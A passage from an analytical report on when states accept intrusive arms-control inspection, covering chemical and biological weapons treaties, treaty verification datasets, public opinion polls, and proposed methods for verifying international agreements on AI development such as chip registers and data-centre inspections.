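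In August 1987 Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told the conference that the Soviet Union would accept challenge inspections with no right of refusal. The United States eventually retreated, as it did in the missile talks, and in July 1991 proposed barring inspectors from some sites and limiting their access to others. American officials feared that other countries would use chemical weapons inspections as an excuse to visit laboratories working on stealth aircraft, according to the Deseret News' *U.S. eases treaty demand for open and immediate chemical arms inspections*.

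Governments grew more afraid of chemical weapons during these years. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops from 1983, and in March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand people. Coalition soldiers carried gas masks into the 1991 war because they expected Iraq to use gas on them too. Tucker recounts in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that in May 1991, soon after the war, President Bush promised that the United States would give up chemical weapons for every purpose, including retaliation, once a treaty took effect.

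Two months later, his government asked for weaker inspections. Alarm about gas seems to have made the United States more willing to ban the weapon but not more willing to open its secret sites. The request for weaker inspections may even have helped the treaty. A critical brief, the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that these two American concessions sped up the talks. The conference finished the treaty text on 3 September 1992, and 130 countries signed it the following January, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994).

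Meanwhile, from the late 1980s, British officials carried out trial challenge inspections at their own government's sites, mainly to learn how to protect secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office described the lessons, which support managed access, at a workshop recorded in Tucker's *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2002). Hosts could allow some access to even the most sensitive buildings if they prepared carefully and set limits. Being open helped wherever there was nothing to protect, although inspectors grew suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

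### Why the chemical industry helped

Governments also ran trial inspections at working chemical plants, with the companies' cooperation. The industry had good reason to help, because European companies had sold Iraq equipment and ingredients for its poison gas, and the scandal embarrassed even companies that had sold it nothing. The trade was hard to police because many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. The GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) notes, for example, that thiodiglycol is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint pen ink.

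Inspections under a treaty would let honest chemical companies show that they weren't helping to make weapons, and the companies preferred one set of rules to differing national export bans. In September 1989, industry representatives met government officials in Canberra and endorsed a ban on chemical weapons. They later advised the negotiators on how inspectors could check a plant without learning its production methods.

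The treaty also made staying out expensive. The Arms Control Association explains that member countries would gradually stop trading certain chemicals with countries that had not joined. By the time the US Senate voted on the treaty in April 1997, the main American chemical trade association was lobbying for it, warning that its members could otherwise lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. The industry was now supporting inspections of its own factories, though probably more out of fear of lost sales and a bad reputation than fear of chemical weapons.

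### How a challenge inspection works

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask the head of the OPCW to inspect any place on the other's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member executive council then has twelve hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority. Tucker notes that neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the treaty's verification annex, sets out the rest of the procedure. The host must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The inspectors can then watch the exits and check vehicles that leave while the two sides negotiate the exact boundary of the inspection and what the inspectors may see. The host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have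 84 hours to finish unless the host agrees to more.

Inside the site, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to whether banned chemicals or their residues are present. In a large complex, it can limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way. For instance, an air force could put a sheet over a secret aircraft and let inspectors wipe the hangar floor for traces of nerve agent.

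These rules cover more places than Bush's open invitation, since they include private property, but they give inspectors much slower access. Counting the twelve hours' notice before inspectors land, a violator could have five days before they enter. In that time it would struggle to remove every trace of a nerve agent or to drive truckloads of shells past inspectors at the gate, but it could easily get rid of documents.

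No member had requested a challenge inspection by August 2002, according to Tucker, and none appears to have requested one since. Yet the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty in the treaty's first five years, and Cuba accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay. Britain accused Russia in 2018 of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, but it asked the OPCW to test samples in England and did not request an inspection in Russia. Tucker suggests that governments hesitate because a request could reveal their intelligence sources and provoke a retaliatory inspection. An inspection that found nothing might also seem to clear a guilty country.

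A 1998 American law also lets the president refuse an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, warned that other governments would copy such exemptions and use them against American requests. The United States also fell behind on its early obligations under the treaty, according to the Acronym Institute.

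Governments have never used challenge inspection, the most intrusive part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But OPCW inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants and watched governments destroy their declared weapons stocks. The United States destroyed the last of these stocks worldwide in July 2023.

### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

Governments once considered biological weapons easier to ban than chemical weapons. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because armies still valued gas and would want proof that others had given it up. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers thought they were slow and unpredictable, and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons.

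The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, but the five permanent members can veto an investigation of themselves. American and British officials doubted that anyone could verify the ban, and accepted it partly because they did not think a violation would bring much advantage. This fits Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a deal needs less detection when there is less to gain from cheating.

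The Soviet Union thought it had a great deal to gain from biological weapons. Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes and factories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth about the accident, but they did not learn how large the programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

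President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. American and British experts saw several of the civilian institutes, and Russian experts visited American sites, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The visits ended in the mid-1990s, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The experience left American drug companies warier of inspection, since a country that had run a huge illegal programme had sent its experts into plants that few people suspected of wrongdoing.

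### The protocol talks and the American rejection

The Soviet deception and the discovery of Iraq's programme gave governments strong reasons to add verification to the biological ban. They began negotiating a legally binding protocol in January 1995. In spring 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, circulated a compromise text that borrowed a lot from the chemical treaty but gave inspectors less power.

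| | Chemical treaty (1993) | Draft biological protocol (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | Weapons, former weapons plants and many civilian chemical plants | Biodefence work, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other sites |
| **Routine visits** | Inspectors check declared sites against the declarations | A limited number of visits, with the host deciding what visitors see |
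| **Visits on suspicion** | Go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them | Go ahead at a suspected facility only if a majority of the council approves |
| **Protection of secrets** | Managed access | Managed access |

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft and that further changes would not help. He said the draft would not improve the ability to verify the ban, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American officials also worried that it would weaken export controls. The talks collapsed because the group worked by consensus.

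The two main American objections, that the draft was too weak and that it was too revealing, are compatible. Inspectors would have visited sites that governments had declared, such as drug factories and biodefence laboratories, and might have learned valuable secrets there. A government with an illegal programme would have hidden it elsewhere. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, American officials thought the monitoring fell short of the transparency requirement and already exceeded the security requirement.

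American negotiators were partly responsible for the weakness they complained about. To protect companies and biodefence work, they had pressed for the majority vote and for limits on routine visits. The new Bush administration generally disliked treaties of this kind and was about to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the Clinton administration had already been divided over the protocol. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls. Countries including China and Iran also objected to the text, while European governments were ready to accept it.

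In early September 2001 The New York Times revealed some of the secret work of American biodefence programmes. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts bought on the open market, to see whether anyone would notice. It was also planning to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax to test its vaccine. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but inspectors might have struggled to distinguish it from a weapons programme. The Nevada project also supported the argument that inspection would fail, because it showed how small and ordinary a germ factory could be.

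### The anthrax letters

In September 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. Coming so soon after the attacks of 11 September, the letters made Americans more afraid of biological weapons than they had been for decades. This is close to an ideal test of whether greater fear makes a nation accept more intrusive monitoring, because the American government had rejected inspection less than two months before.

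The United States did not change its position on international inspection. In November the American under secretary of state, John Bolton, accused Iraq, North Korea and others of having biological weapons programmes, and told a conference of the treaty's members that the protocol was dead. The United States proposed instead that each country pass its own criminal laws and tighten security in its laboratories. On the last day of the conference it asked the other members to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year.

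Monitoring did increase inside the United States. The anthrax letters led to new laws that required laboratories with dangerous germs to register with the government, admit its inspectors and submit their staff to background checks. Fear of the germs overcame the scientists' dislike of inspection but not the worry that foreign inspectors would take secrets home, so American officials accepted intrusive monitoring of American laboratories only by other American officials.

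The origin of the anthrax letters may also have weakened the case for international inspectors. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, although some scientists have questioned the evidence. Inspectors would have found anthrax there, but the laboratory had a good reason to keep it. The sender was still unknown in 2001, however, so the letters' origin cannot explain why the administration held to its position.

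### Why only one has inspectors

Military value explains the difference poorly. By the time the chemical treaty was ready, the United States had little use for gas. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the stockpile, and in 1990 Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks while each other's inspectors watched, as *George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agree to end production* (2010) describes. This made gas easier to ban. But the United States had given up biological weapons twenty years earlier. If low military value were enough to make inspection acceptable, the United States should have accepted biological inspectors first.

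Governments may have no motive for inspection when a weapon has little military value, as was the case in 1972. James Lewis wrote in August 2026 for CEPA, a Washington research institute, that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use and may infect the attacker. A government that believes this will see little reason to pay for inspectors, however frightening the disease is.

Industry's attitude fits better. Chemical companies wanted the chemical weapons treaty, whereas American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological protocol and wanted challenge inspections to require prior approval. The drug companies had less to gain, because nobody blamed them for Iraq's weapons and the protocol offered no comparable trade benefit. They also had more to lose, because a drug may take ten years to develop and a competitor who learned how to make it could save much of the cost.

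But European drug companies had similar secrets, and their governments still backed the protocol, so industry's opposition was not decisive everywhere. In Washington, the Pentagon and the biodefence laboratories also objected, for separate reasons. It is hard to say whether the United States would have accepted the draft with the companies' support, but Mahley's first objection, that the protocol would not catch cheats, would still have applied.

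The two technologies also differ in how easily an inspector can tell a weapon from a legitimate product. This is difficult for both, and both are, in Vaynman and Volpe's terms, widely used in the civilian economy. In August 1998 American missiles destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory after a soil sample seemed to contain an ingredient of nerve gas, but the evidence turned out to be very weak. CEPA describes this as a case of suspected biological weapons, but the American accusation concerned chemical ones. Inspectors inside the factory could probably have settled the question, because nerve agents and their residues are specific molecules with almost no peaceful use.

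Germs are more ambiguous evidence of a weapons programme than chemicals are. A laboratory may hold anthrax to make a vaccine, and the bacterium also occurs naturally in soil. Inspectors also learn less from quantity. An army needs tons of gas, and the tanks, shells and storage bunkers are hard to conceal, but a biological programme can grow what it needs from one vial within days or weeks, so it can destroy its stock before a visit and start again afterwards. Chemical inspectors also had an obvious first job, watching the United States and Russia destroy about 70,000 tons of declared weapons, while no country admitted to having a biological stockpile.

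Both cases involved secrets, as the retreat of 1991 shows. Managed access worked better for chemicals because the host could hide the secret without hiding the evidence. Inspectors could test for nerve gas without seeing the shape of an aircraft or learning the temperature at which a company made its pesticide. In a biological plant, the germ may be both the evidence and the secret. A company's specially bred strain is often its most valuable property, and anyone who steals a sample can grow more. A biodefence laboratory has a similar problem, because an enemy who sees a list of the germs it can protect soldiers against also learns which ones it cannot.

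This overlap seems to be the best single explanation. It explains the objections of both the companies and the military, and why a solution that had worked for one treaty was less convincing in the other. Inspectors could partly get around the overlap by testing for a few named germs without keeping samples, but they would miss any germ that nobody had thought to name.

The last possible explanation, belief that inspection would work, is hard to separate from politics. CIA Director James Woolsey told the Senate in 1994 that he could not be highly confident of detecting chemical cheating, especially on a small scale. *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, another Heritage Foundation paper, went further and argued that inspectors could not catch anyone serious about hiding violations. The Senate approved the treaty anyway. In 2001 a different administration treated similar doubts about the biological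 protocol as a reason to reject it.

Officials had better grounds for doubting that biological weapons could be monitored than they had for chemical weapons. Inspectors with unlimited legal access had missed Iraq's biological warheads, so a few managed visits a year did not look promising. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some experts have since come to believe that true verification of the biological ban may be impossible. The European governments that supported the protocol had seen the same evidence about Iraq but thought that declarations and occasional visits would at least make cheating harder, which suggests that they had a lower standard.

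### Talks since 2022 and the proposal for AI verification

The members of the biological weapons ban did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Verification is one of the group's seven subjects. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group had hoped to finish by December 2025 but failed to agree on a final report that month.

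Governments had several reasons for alarm in this period. The Covid pandemic had shown how much harm a new virus could do. The State Department's April 2025 report raised concerns about biological research in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that the working group's chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened a session in August 2026 by citing reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses unknown in nature.

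In September 2025 this alarm seemed to have changed the American position. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "reckless experiments" abroad had caused the pandemic and that many countries were continuing dangerous research. He announced that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was a surprise after 24 years of American reluctance. Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant", and he urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening even if they doubted the technology.

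Very little followed the speech. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a specialist who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, found no fact sheet, working paper or official explanation in the weeks afterwards. On 15 December 2025, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva, advertised as *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help countries fill in their voluntary declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

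Most of these tools would work on data governments or companies already hold. They might reveal suspicious activity, but none would let a foreign inspector into an American laboratory. The proposal is therefore weak evidence that fear has made the United States more willing to accept intrusive monitoring. It may instead show an interest in non-intrusive monitoring. The Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that AI can help members collect and compare information but cannot create a verification system they have not agreed to.

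The United States has also been cautious in the working group. The Trench describes a proposal in the group's draft report for a further working group to develop verification measures, "including possible legally binding measures". In August 2026 the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". India wanted any measures to apply equally to every member, and CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of recent talks. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the text, but they can withdraw their agreement until the whole report is settled.

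The Trump administration has been reviving biosecurity work it had earlier cut, amid fears that AI could enable an attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. As after the anthrax letters, greater fear has led the United States to do more at home, but it has not offered to admit outside inspectors.

The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that biological weapons could bring "a catastrophe from which the world might never recover" and that the treaty still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding"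 if the delegates fail to agree on their report (CBW Events).

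## What treaty datasets and opinion surveys show

Most of the negotiations described so far involved the same two governments, so they may be a poor guide to how states behave in general. A weak link between danger and monitoring could also be visible across many treaties but not in single cases. Wan and colleagues, at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, looked for such a link in 31 arms control agreements. Pollsters have occasionally asked ordinary people about inspection, and one survey also asked how worried they were about nuclear war.

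### How the Uppsala scores work

Wan and colleagues gave each agreement a verification score from 0 to 100 that combines six features. The number of separate verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the most weight, at 2.0 each. The next two features, at 1.5 each, are whether inspections happen automatically or the host can delay or refuse them, and how many stages of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover. The inspectors' independence and any provisions on national technical means have less weight.

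The agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons.

| | Score | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| **START I** | 58.69 | Visits to missile bases, factories and storage sites |
| **New START** | 56.84 | Up to 18 visits a year |
| **INF Treaty** | 53.74 | Visits to declared missile sites, and a permanent watch at one factory on each side |
| **Iran deal of 2015** | 48.82 | Daily access to Natanz on request |
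| **Open Skies Treaty** | 36.47 | Observation flights over members' territory |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | 18.82 | No inspectors |
| **Antarctic Treaty** | 17.35 | Inspectors may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time |
| **Seabed Treaty** | 13.82 | Mostly observation from outside |

Scores vary much more among treaties on dangerous weapons than between the two groups. START I and the Biological Weapons Convention both cover weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people, but their scores differ by almost 40 points. The Open Skies Treaty, which restricts no weapons, scores above the high-risk average.

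Wan and colleagues attribute such outliers to politics. They attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", saying that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous verification from each other. This explanation is plausible for the three missile treaties but not for the Iran deal, which opened only Iran to new inspections.

### What the gap can show

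The four highest scores probably account for much of the gap. If about half of the 31 agreements counted as high-risk, leaving out these four would lower the high-risk average by at least 6.5 points, nearly half the difference. Washington and Moscow signed three of the four between 1987 and 2010, when they were on fairly good terms. The gap may therefore reflect improving relations between these two countries as much as a general response to danger.

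The score is also a poor measure of intrusiveness. The Antarctic Treaty gives inspectors freer access than almost any other agreement, yet it scores below the biological weapons ban. Provisions on national technical means add points, although SALT I relied on those means instead of inspectors. The weights are probably a smaller problem, because Wan and colleagues let readers change them and still report mixed results when all six features count equally.

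The risk categories are harder to defend. Wan and colleagues compare verification with the "objective danger" of the weapons, but the claim concerns how dangerous governments thought the weapons were. President Nixon's advisers, for example, saw little use in biological weapons. If danger is judged by their view, the claim would predict the biological weapons ban's low verification score. A single risk category also doesn't distinguish between a danger that countries share and an advantage that a rival could gain.

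The scores describe what treaties allow, not what happened afterwards. New START scores 56.84 points even though inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. The dataset also leaves out failed talks. Counting these as zero would lower the averages for both high-risk and less dangerous weapons, so it is hard to say how the gap between them would change.

Wan and colleagues did this work in a two-day online research sprint in April 2026, in which more than 20 teams used the same datasets, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. It is a useful first attempt, and nobody else seems to have asked the question so directly. It suggests that signed agreements on more dangerous weapons tend to have more elaborate verification. It is weak evidence about states' willingness to be monitored, because fear could have led them to demand more verification without making any of them more willing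 to accept it.

### When states agree to inspection, and by whom

Another team from the sprint, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they provide in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. The largest group, nearly 40%, provides none. The team calls this lack of oversight a political choice. In some cases it may have been a sensible one, since the naval powers of the 1920s could count each other's battleships without inspectors. Some of the agreements also date from a time when hardly anyone had thought of international inspection.

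Tefera and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. New verified agreements were therefore most common just after the Cold War, when the danger of a superpower war was falling. This is the opposite of what we would expect if nations accepted more monitoring as a technology seemed more dangerous. Fear may still have helped start the process, since talks on long-range missiles and chemical weapons were already under way in the tense early 1980s.

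They explain this by arguing that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", but they also write that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating. These statements are hard to reconcile, because states that trust each other should worry less about cheating. Vaynman's account, in which inspection appeals to enemies who have become unsure of each other, fits the 1990s better than an explanation based on trust.

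Egel and Vaynman, writing in War on the Rocks, list the belief that arms control has to wait for better relations among five mistakes in the current debate. The Limited Test Ban Treaty supports their view, since it came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but it had no inspectors. Good relations may matter more for inspection than for arms control in general.

The count by decade also has two weaknesses. Tefera and colleagues define verified compliance as checking by an independent body, but their examples include the INF Treaty and START, under which the two parties inspected each other, and SALT, which had no inspectors. The count also covers only new treaties, so it misses the spread of old ones. Most of the IAEA's additional protocols took effect after 2000, so dozens of governments opened more buildings to inspectors in a decade for which the count is zero.

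*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among many states, they do so under only 53%, and an international organisation handles the rest. International organisations run 21% of all the mechanisms, but nine of the 13 that provide for challenge inspections.

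Chennery and colleagues also find that international inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while inspectors from rival states get a closer look at particular items, such as the warheads on one missile. This fits the transparency–security trade-off, because a rival who can move around a base may learn more of military use than one who examines a single missile. However, the numbers are small, and a state's choice of inspector depends on how many countries join the agreement as well as on what it wants to hide.

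Andersson Sundén and colleagues (who count 33 treaties in the data, while the other teams count 31) found ten clauses protecting national technical means and seven banning concealment, all in treaties between two states. Because such clauses raise a treaty's verification score, the superpowers' treaties with each other gain points that larger agreements do not, whatever the weapon.

### Other studies of treaties

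The larger scholarly studies mostly examine factors other than danger. Vaynman's catalogue tests the effect of uncertainty about a rival, and Vaynman and Volpe's cases test that of a technology's civilian uses. Kreps, in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, assembled a dataset of all arms control agreements proposed since 1945, including those that never took effect. Her accompanying article examines why states make some agreements more legally binding than others. If someone added a measure of how dangerous governments thought each weapon was at the time, her dataset would allow a better test of danger's effect than one limited to successful treaties.

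*Arms Control Procedure* (Portnoy 1971) cites a study by R. D. Burns of agreements made between 1919 and 1939, in which states broke treaties with elaborate inspection more often than those without it. Burns did not think inspection caused the violations. The victors had imposed the most heavily inspected treaty, Versailles, on a defeated Germany, and states tended to break imposed treaties and keep the ones they had negotiated. Iraq after 1991 would fit the same pattern. Analysts who use a dataset that doesn't separate imposed from negotiated inspection will attribute the effects of defeat to the danger of the technology.

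### A poll in six countries, 1958

The best evidence that fear makes people favour inspection is a March 1958 survey. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) proposed that any disarmament treaty include "inspection by the people", a legal duty for citizens to report secret weapons work to an international authority. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, arranged for polling organisations to ask people whether they would report such work.

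Interviewers asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would use regular inspections to make sure no nation, "including Russia and the United States", made nuclear bombs or missiles. They then asked whether reporting violations should be everyone's duty, and whether respondents would personally report someone who was secretly making forbidden weapons. They also asked, separately, how worried people were about a world war with nuclear weapons.

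| | People asked | Favoured inspection | Would report a violation | Yes to all three questions | Rank by share "very worried" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 200 | 91% | 83% | 72% | 1 |
| **West Germany** | 282 | 92% | 73% | 71% | 4 |
| **India** | 250 | 78% | 63% | 60% | 2 |
| **France** | 287 | 85% | 63% | 57% | 3 |
| **United States** | 1,610 | 70% | 80% | 56% | 6 |
| **Britain** | 1,000 | 72% | 50% | 44% | 5 |

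Support was generally higher in countries where people were more worried. The rank correlation between worry and answering yes to all three questions is 0.77, although with only six countries, random rankings would agree that closely about one time in twenty. Evan also found that within every country, people who worried more about nuclear war were more likely to answer yes to all three. This second finding is better evidence because it compares people who live under the same government and face the same rivals. Evan expected support to grow if fear of war grew, unless governments responded by building up collective military security instead.

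A single poll cannot show that worry causes support for inspection. The differences between countries could be explained about as well by how much each had to expose. The United States and Britain, the only two of the six countries with nuclear weapons, had the most to expose and were the least keen on inspection. Acceptance of the Additional Protocol later followed the same pattern.

Fear of a rival seems to have worked against inspection. Americans who opposed the inspection organisation often explained that "Russians couldn't be trusted".

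The samples were uneven. Only 61 of the 250 Indians were women, and 43% of the Japanese were college graduates. Portnoy also criticises the question about reporting "someone" who was secretly making weapons, because many people may not have realised that this could include their own government. They may have thought they were promising to report a criminal. None of the questions described foreign inspectors entering the respondent's own workplace or learning a military secret, so respondents did not have to weigh either possibility before approving.

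Portnoy mentions a similar Norwegian survey from 1964, in which an overwhelming majority favoured the idea. No comparable poll exists for the Soviet Union. When a scientist asked Khrushchev about the plan in 1960, he said he was ready to sign such a proposal "at any time", but less than three years later he refused to admit any test inspectors.

### Surveys since the Cold War

Later polls cover disarmament more than inspection. Steinbruner and Gallagher's *If You Lead, They Will Follow* describes 2007 surveys of 1,247 Americans and 1,601 Russians. When interviewers first asked about a series of smaller reductions, 73% of Americans and 63% of Russians supported eliminating all nuclear weapons under effective verification. When respondents instead chose once from four options, only 38% of Americans and 31% of Russians picked verified elimination. The large gap between the two formats suggests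 that many respondents had no settled view.

The survey also found that about 54% of Americans supported putting every plant that processes nuclear material under the IAEA's control, a proposal that revives the main idea of the Acheson–Lilienthal report. This would be far more intrusive than anything the United States has accepted, but the question did not describe it in terms of what foreign officials might see.

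Alarm may have reduced American support for disarmament. In 2004, 61% of Americans chose eliminating nuclear weapons, with or without verification, as the goal of US policy, but only 45% did in 2007. Steinbruner and Gallagher suggest that official accusations about a secret Iranian weapons programme may explain the fall. Their explanation is a guess based on two polls, but it fits the view that a threatening rival makes people want to keep their own weapons.

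An experiment could show more than these polls can. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of respondents that a technology was more dangerous, then ask everyone whether foreign inspectors should enter laboratories in their own country. A second version could vary whether the danger came from an accident or a rival. No such experiment seems to have been published.

Even clear public support has not determined what governments do. According to Steinbruner and Gallagher, between 60% and 75% of Americans supported a complete ban on nuclear tests for much of the Cold War. Support rose to 80% or more in the Cold War's final years and mostly stayed there, although the danger of nuclear war had receded. The Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. Eight years later, 56% of Americans believed their country was taking part in it.

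## What AI monitoring would involve and what it would expose

Nobody can score AI treaties the way Wan and colleagues scored arms control agreements, because monitoring of advanced AI exists mainly in proposals. But the proposals are detailed enough to show what a state would have to open to inspectors. Under most of them, inspectors would monitor chips. A company makes an AI model in a training run, a calculation that occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training requires data, algorithms and processing power (compute). Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but inspectors can count chips, and very few companies make them.

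*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations, but only four include verification features built into the chips. Most researchers who want technical alternatives to inspectors still include inspectors in their proposals.

### Five forms of monitoring for AI

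| | What it would check | What else it would reveal | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellites and power records** | Whether large data centres exist | The size and layout of sites | Satellites work now; power records need the host's help |
| **Chip registers** | Who owns each AI chip and where it is | Where armies and intelligence agencies do their computing | Feasible for new chips, harder for the millions already sold |
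| **Data-centre inspection** | Whether the declared chips are there | Security, equipment and layout | Possible now, with the host's permission |
| **Hardware that attests to use** | What the chips computed | Ideally nothing more | Partly built, and unproven against a hostile state |
| **Whole-lab inspection** | What a company's staff and AI systems are working on | Nearly everything the company knows | Needs no new technology |

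Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software sorting satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are limited evidence, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Monitoring from outside intrudes little on the watched state, but it cannot show what the chips are computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that such monitoring cannot by itself verify compliance with rules on AI development.

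A chip register would track each chip from the factory to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres, because fewer than twenty plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips. Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that, even after further work, about a million might remain unaccounted for.

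A complete register would also show a rival where a state's armed forces keep their computers. One remedy is to estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers at known places. This might reveal only the chip's general area. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

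An international agency could combine a register with inspections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would share the benefits of AI and check that countries regulate it properly. The agency would start by testing models and later try out data-centre audits and inspections. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would allow only countries that met the agency's standards to import the most advanced chips.

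Countries would get access to chips in return for accepting monitoring, as the United Arab Emirates got access to American reactor technology. This incentive would work best on countries that have to buy their chips abroad. It would work less well on the two countries an AI agreement most needs: the United States, which already controls the export of many chips, and China, where Huawei makes its own. Belfield expects that building the institutions for such an arrangement could take decades.

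*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls data-centre inspections "currently deployable" but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras could watch the chips between visits. However, counting the chips in a rack does not show an inspector what they are calculating.

Attesting hardware is meant to fill this gap. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which equipment that both governments have checked records a cryptographic commitment to the data used in each computation. This is a short string that does not reveal the data but would no longer match if the data were changed. The host later sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments built and guard together. Computers there check that the data match the commitments and that the computation obeyed the rules, and they release only the result of these checks.

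The recording equipment could sit inside the AI chip or beside it. Some recent chips have useful security features, but new ones would take years to design and spread. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it, so devices outside the chip are easier to check. Harack and colleagues think governments could deploy some of these devices within months if they tried hard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

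Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about timing. They describe six independent layers of verification, three that use hardware and three that rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. They expect cheats could get around the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. The human layers could start sooner, but how well they work depends on how loyal the cheats' colleagues are.

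Whole-lab inspection avoids the technical problems by sending human inspectors into a rival's AI companies. They could question employees, examine equipment, and read messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. AI Frontiers points out that most AI companies already keep such records, so giving inspectors access might be as simple as changing some permissions. The inspectors could enforce rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves.

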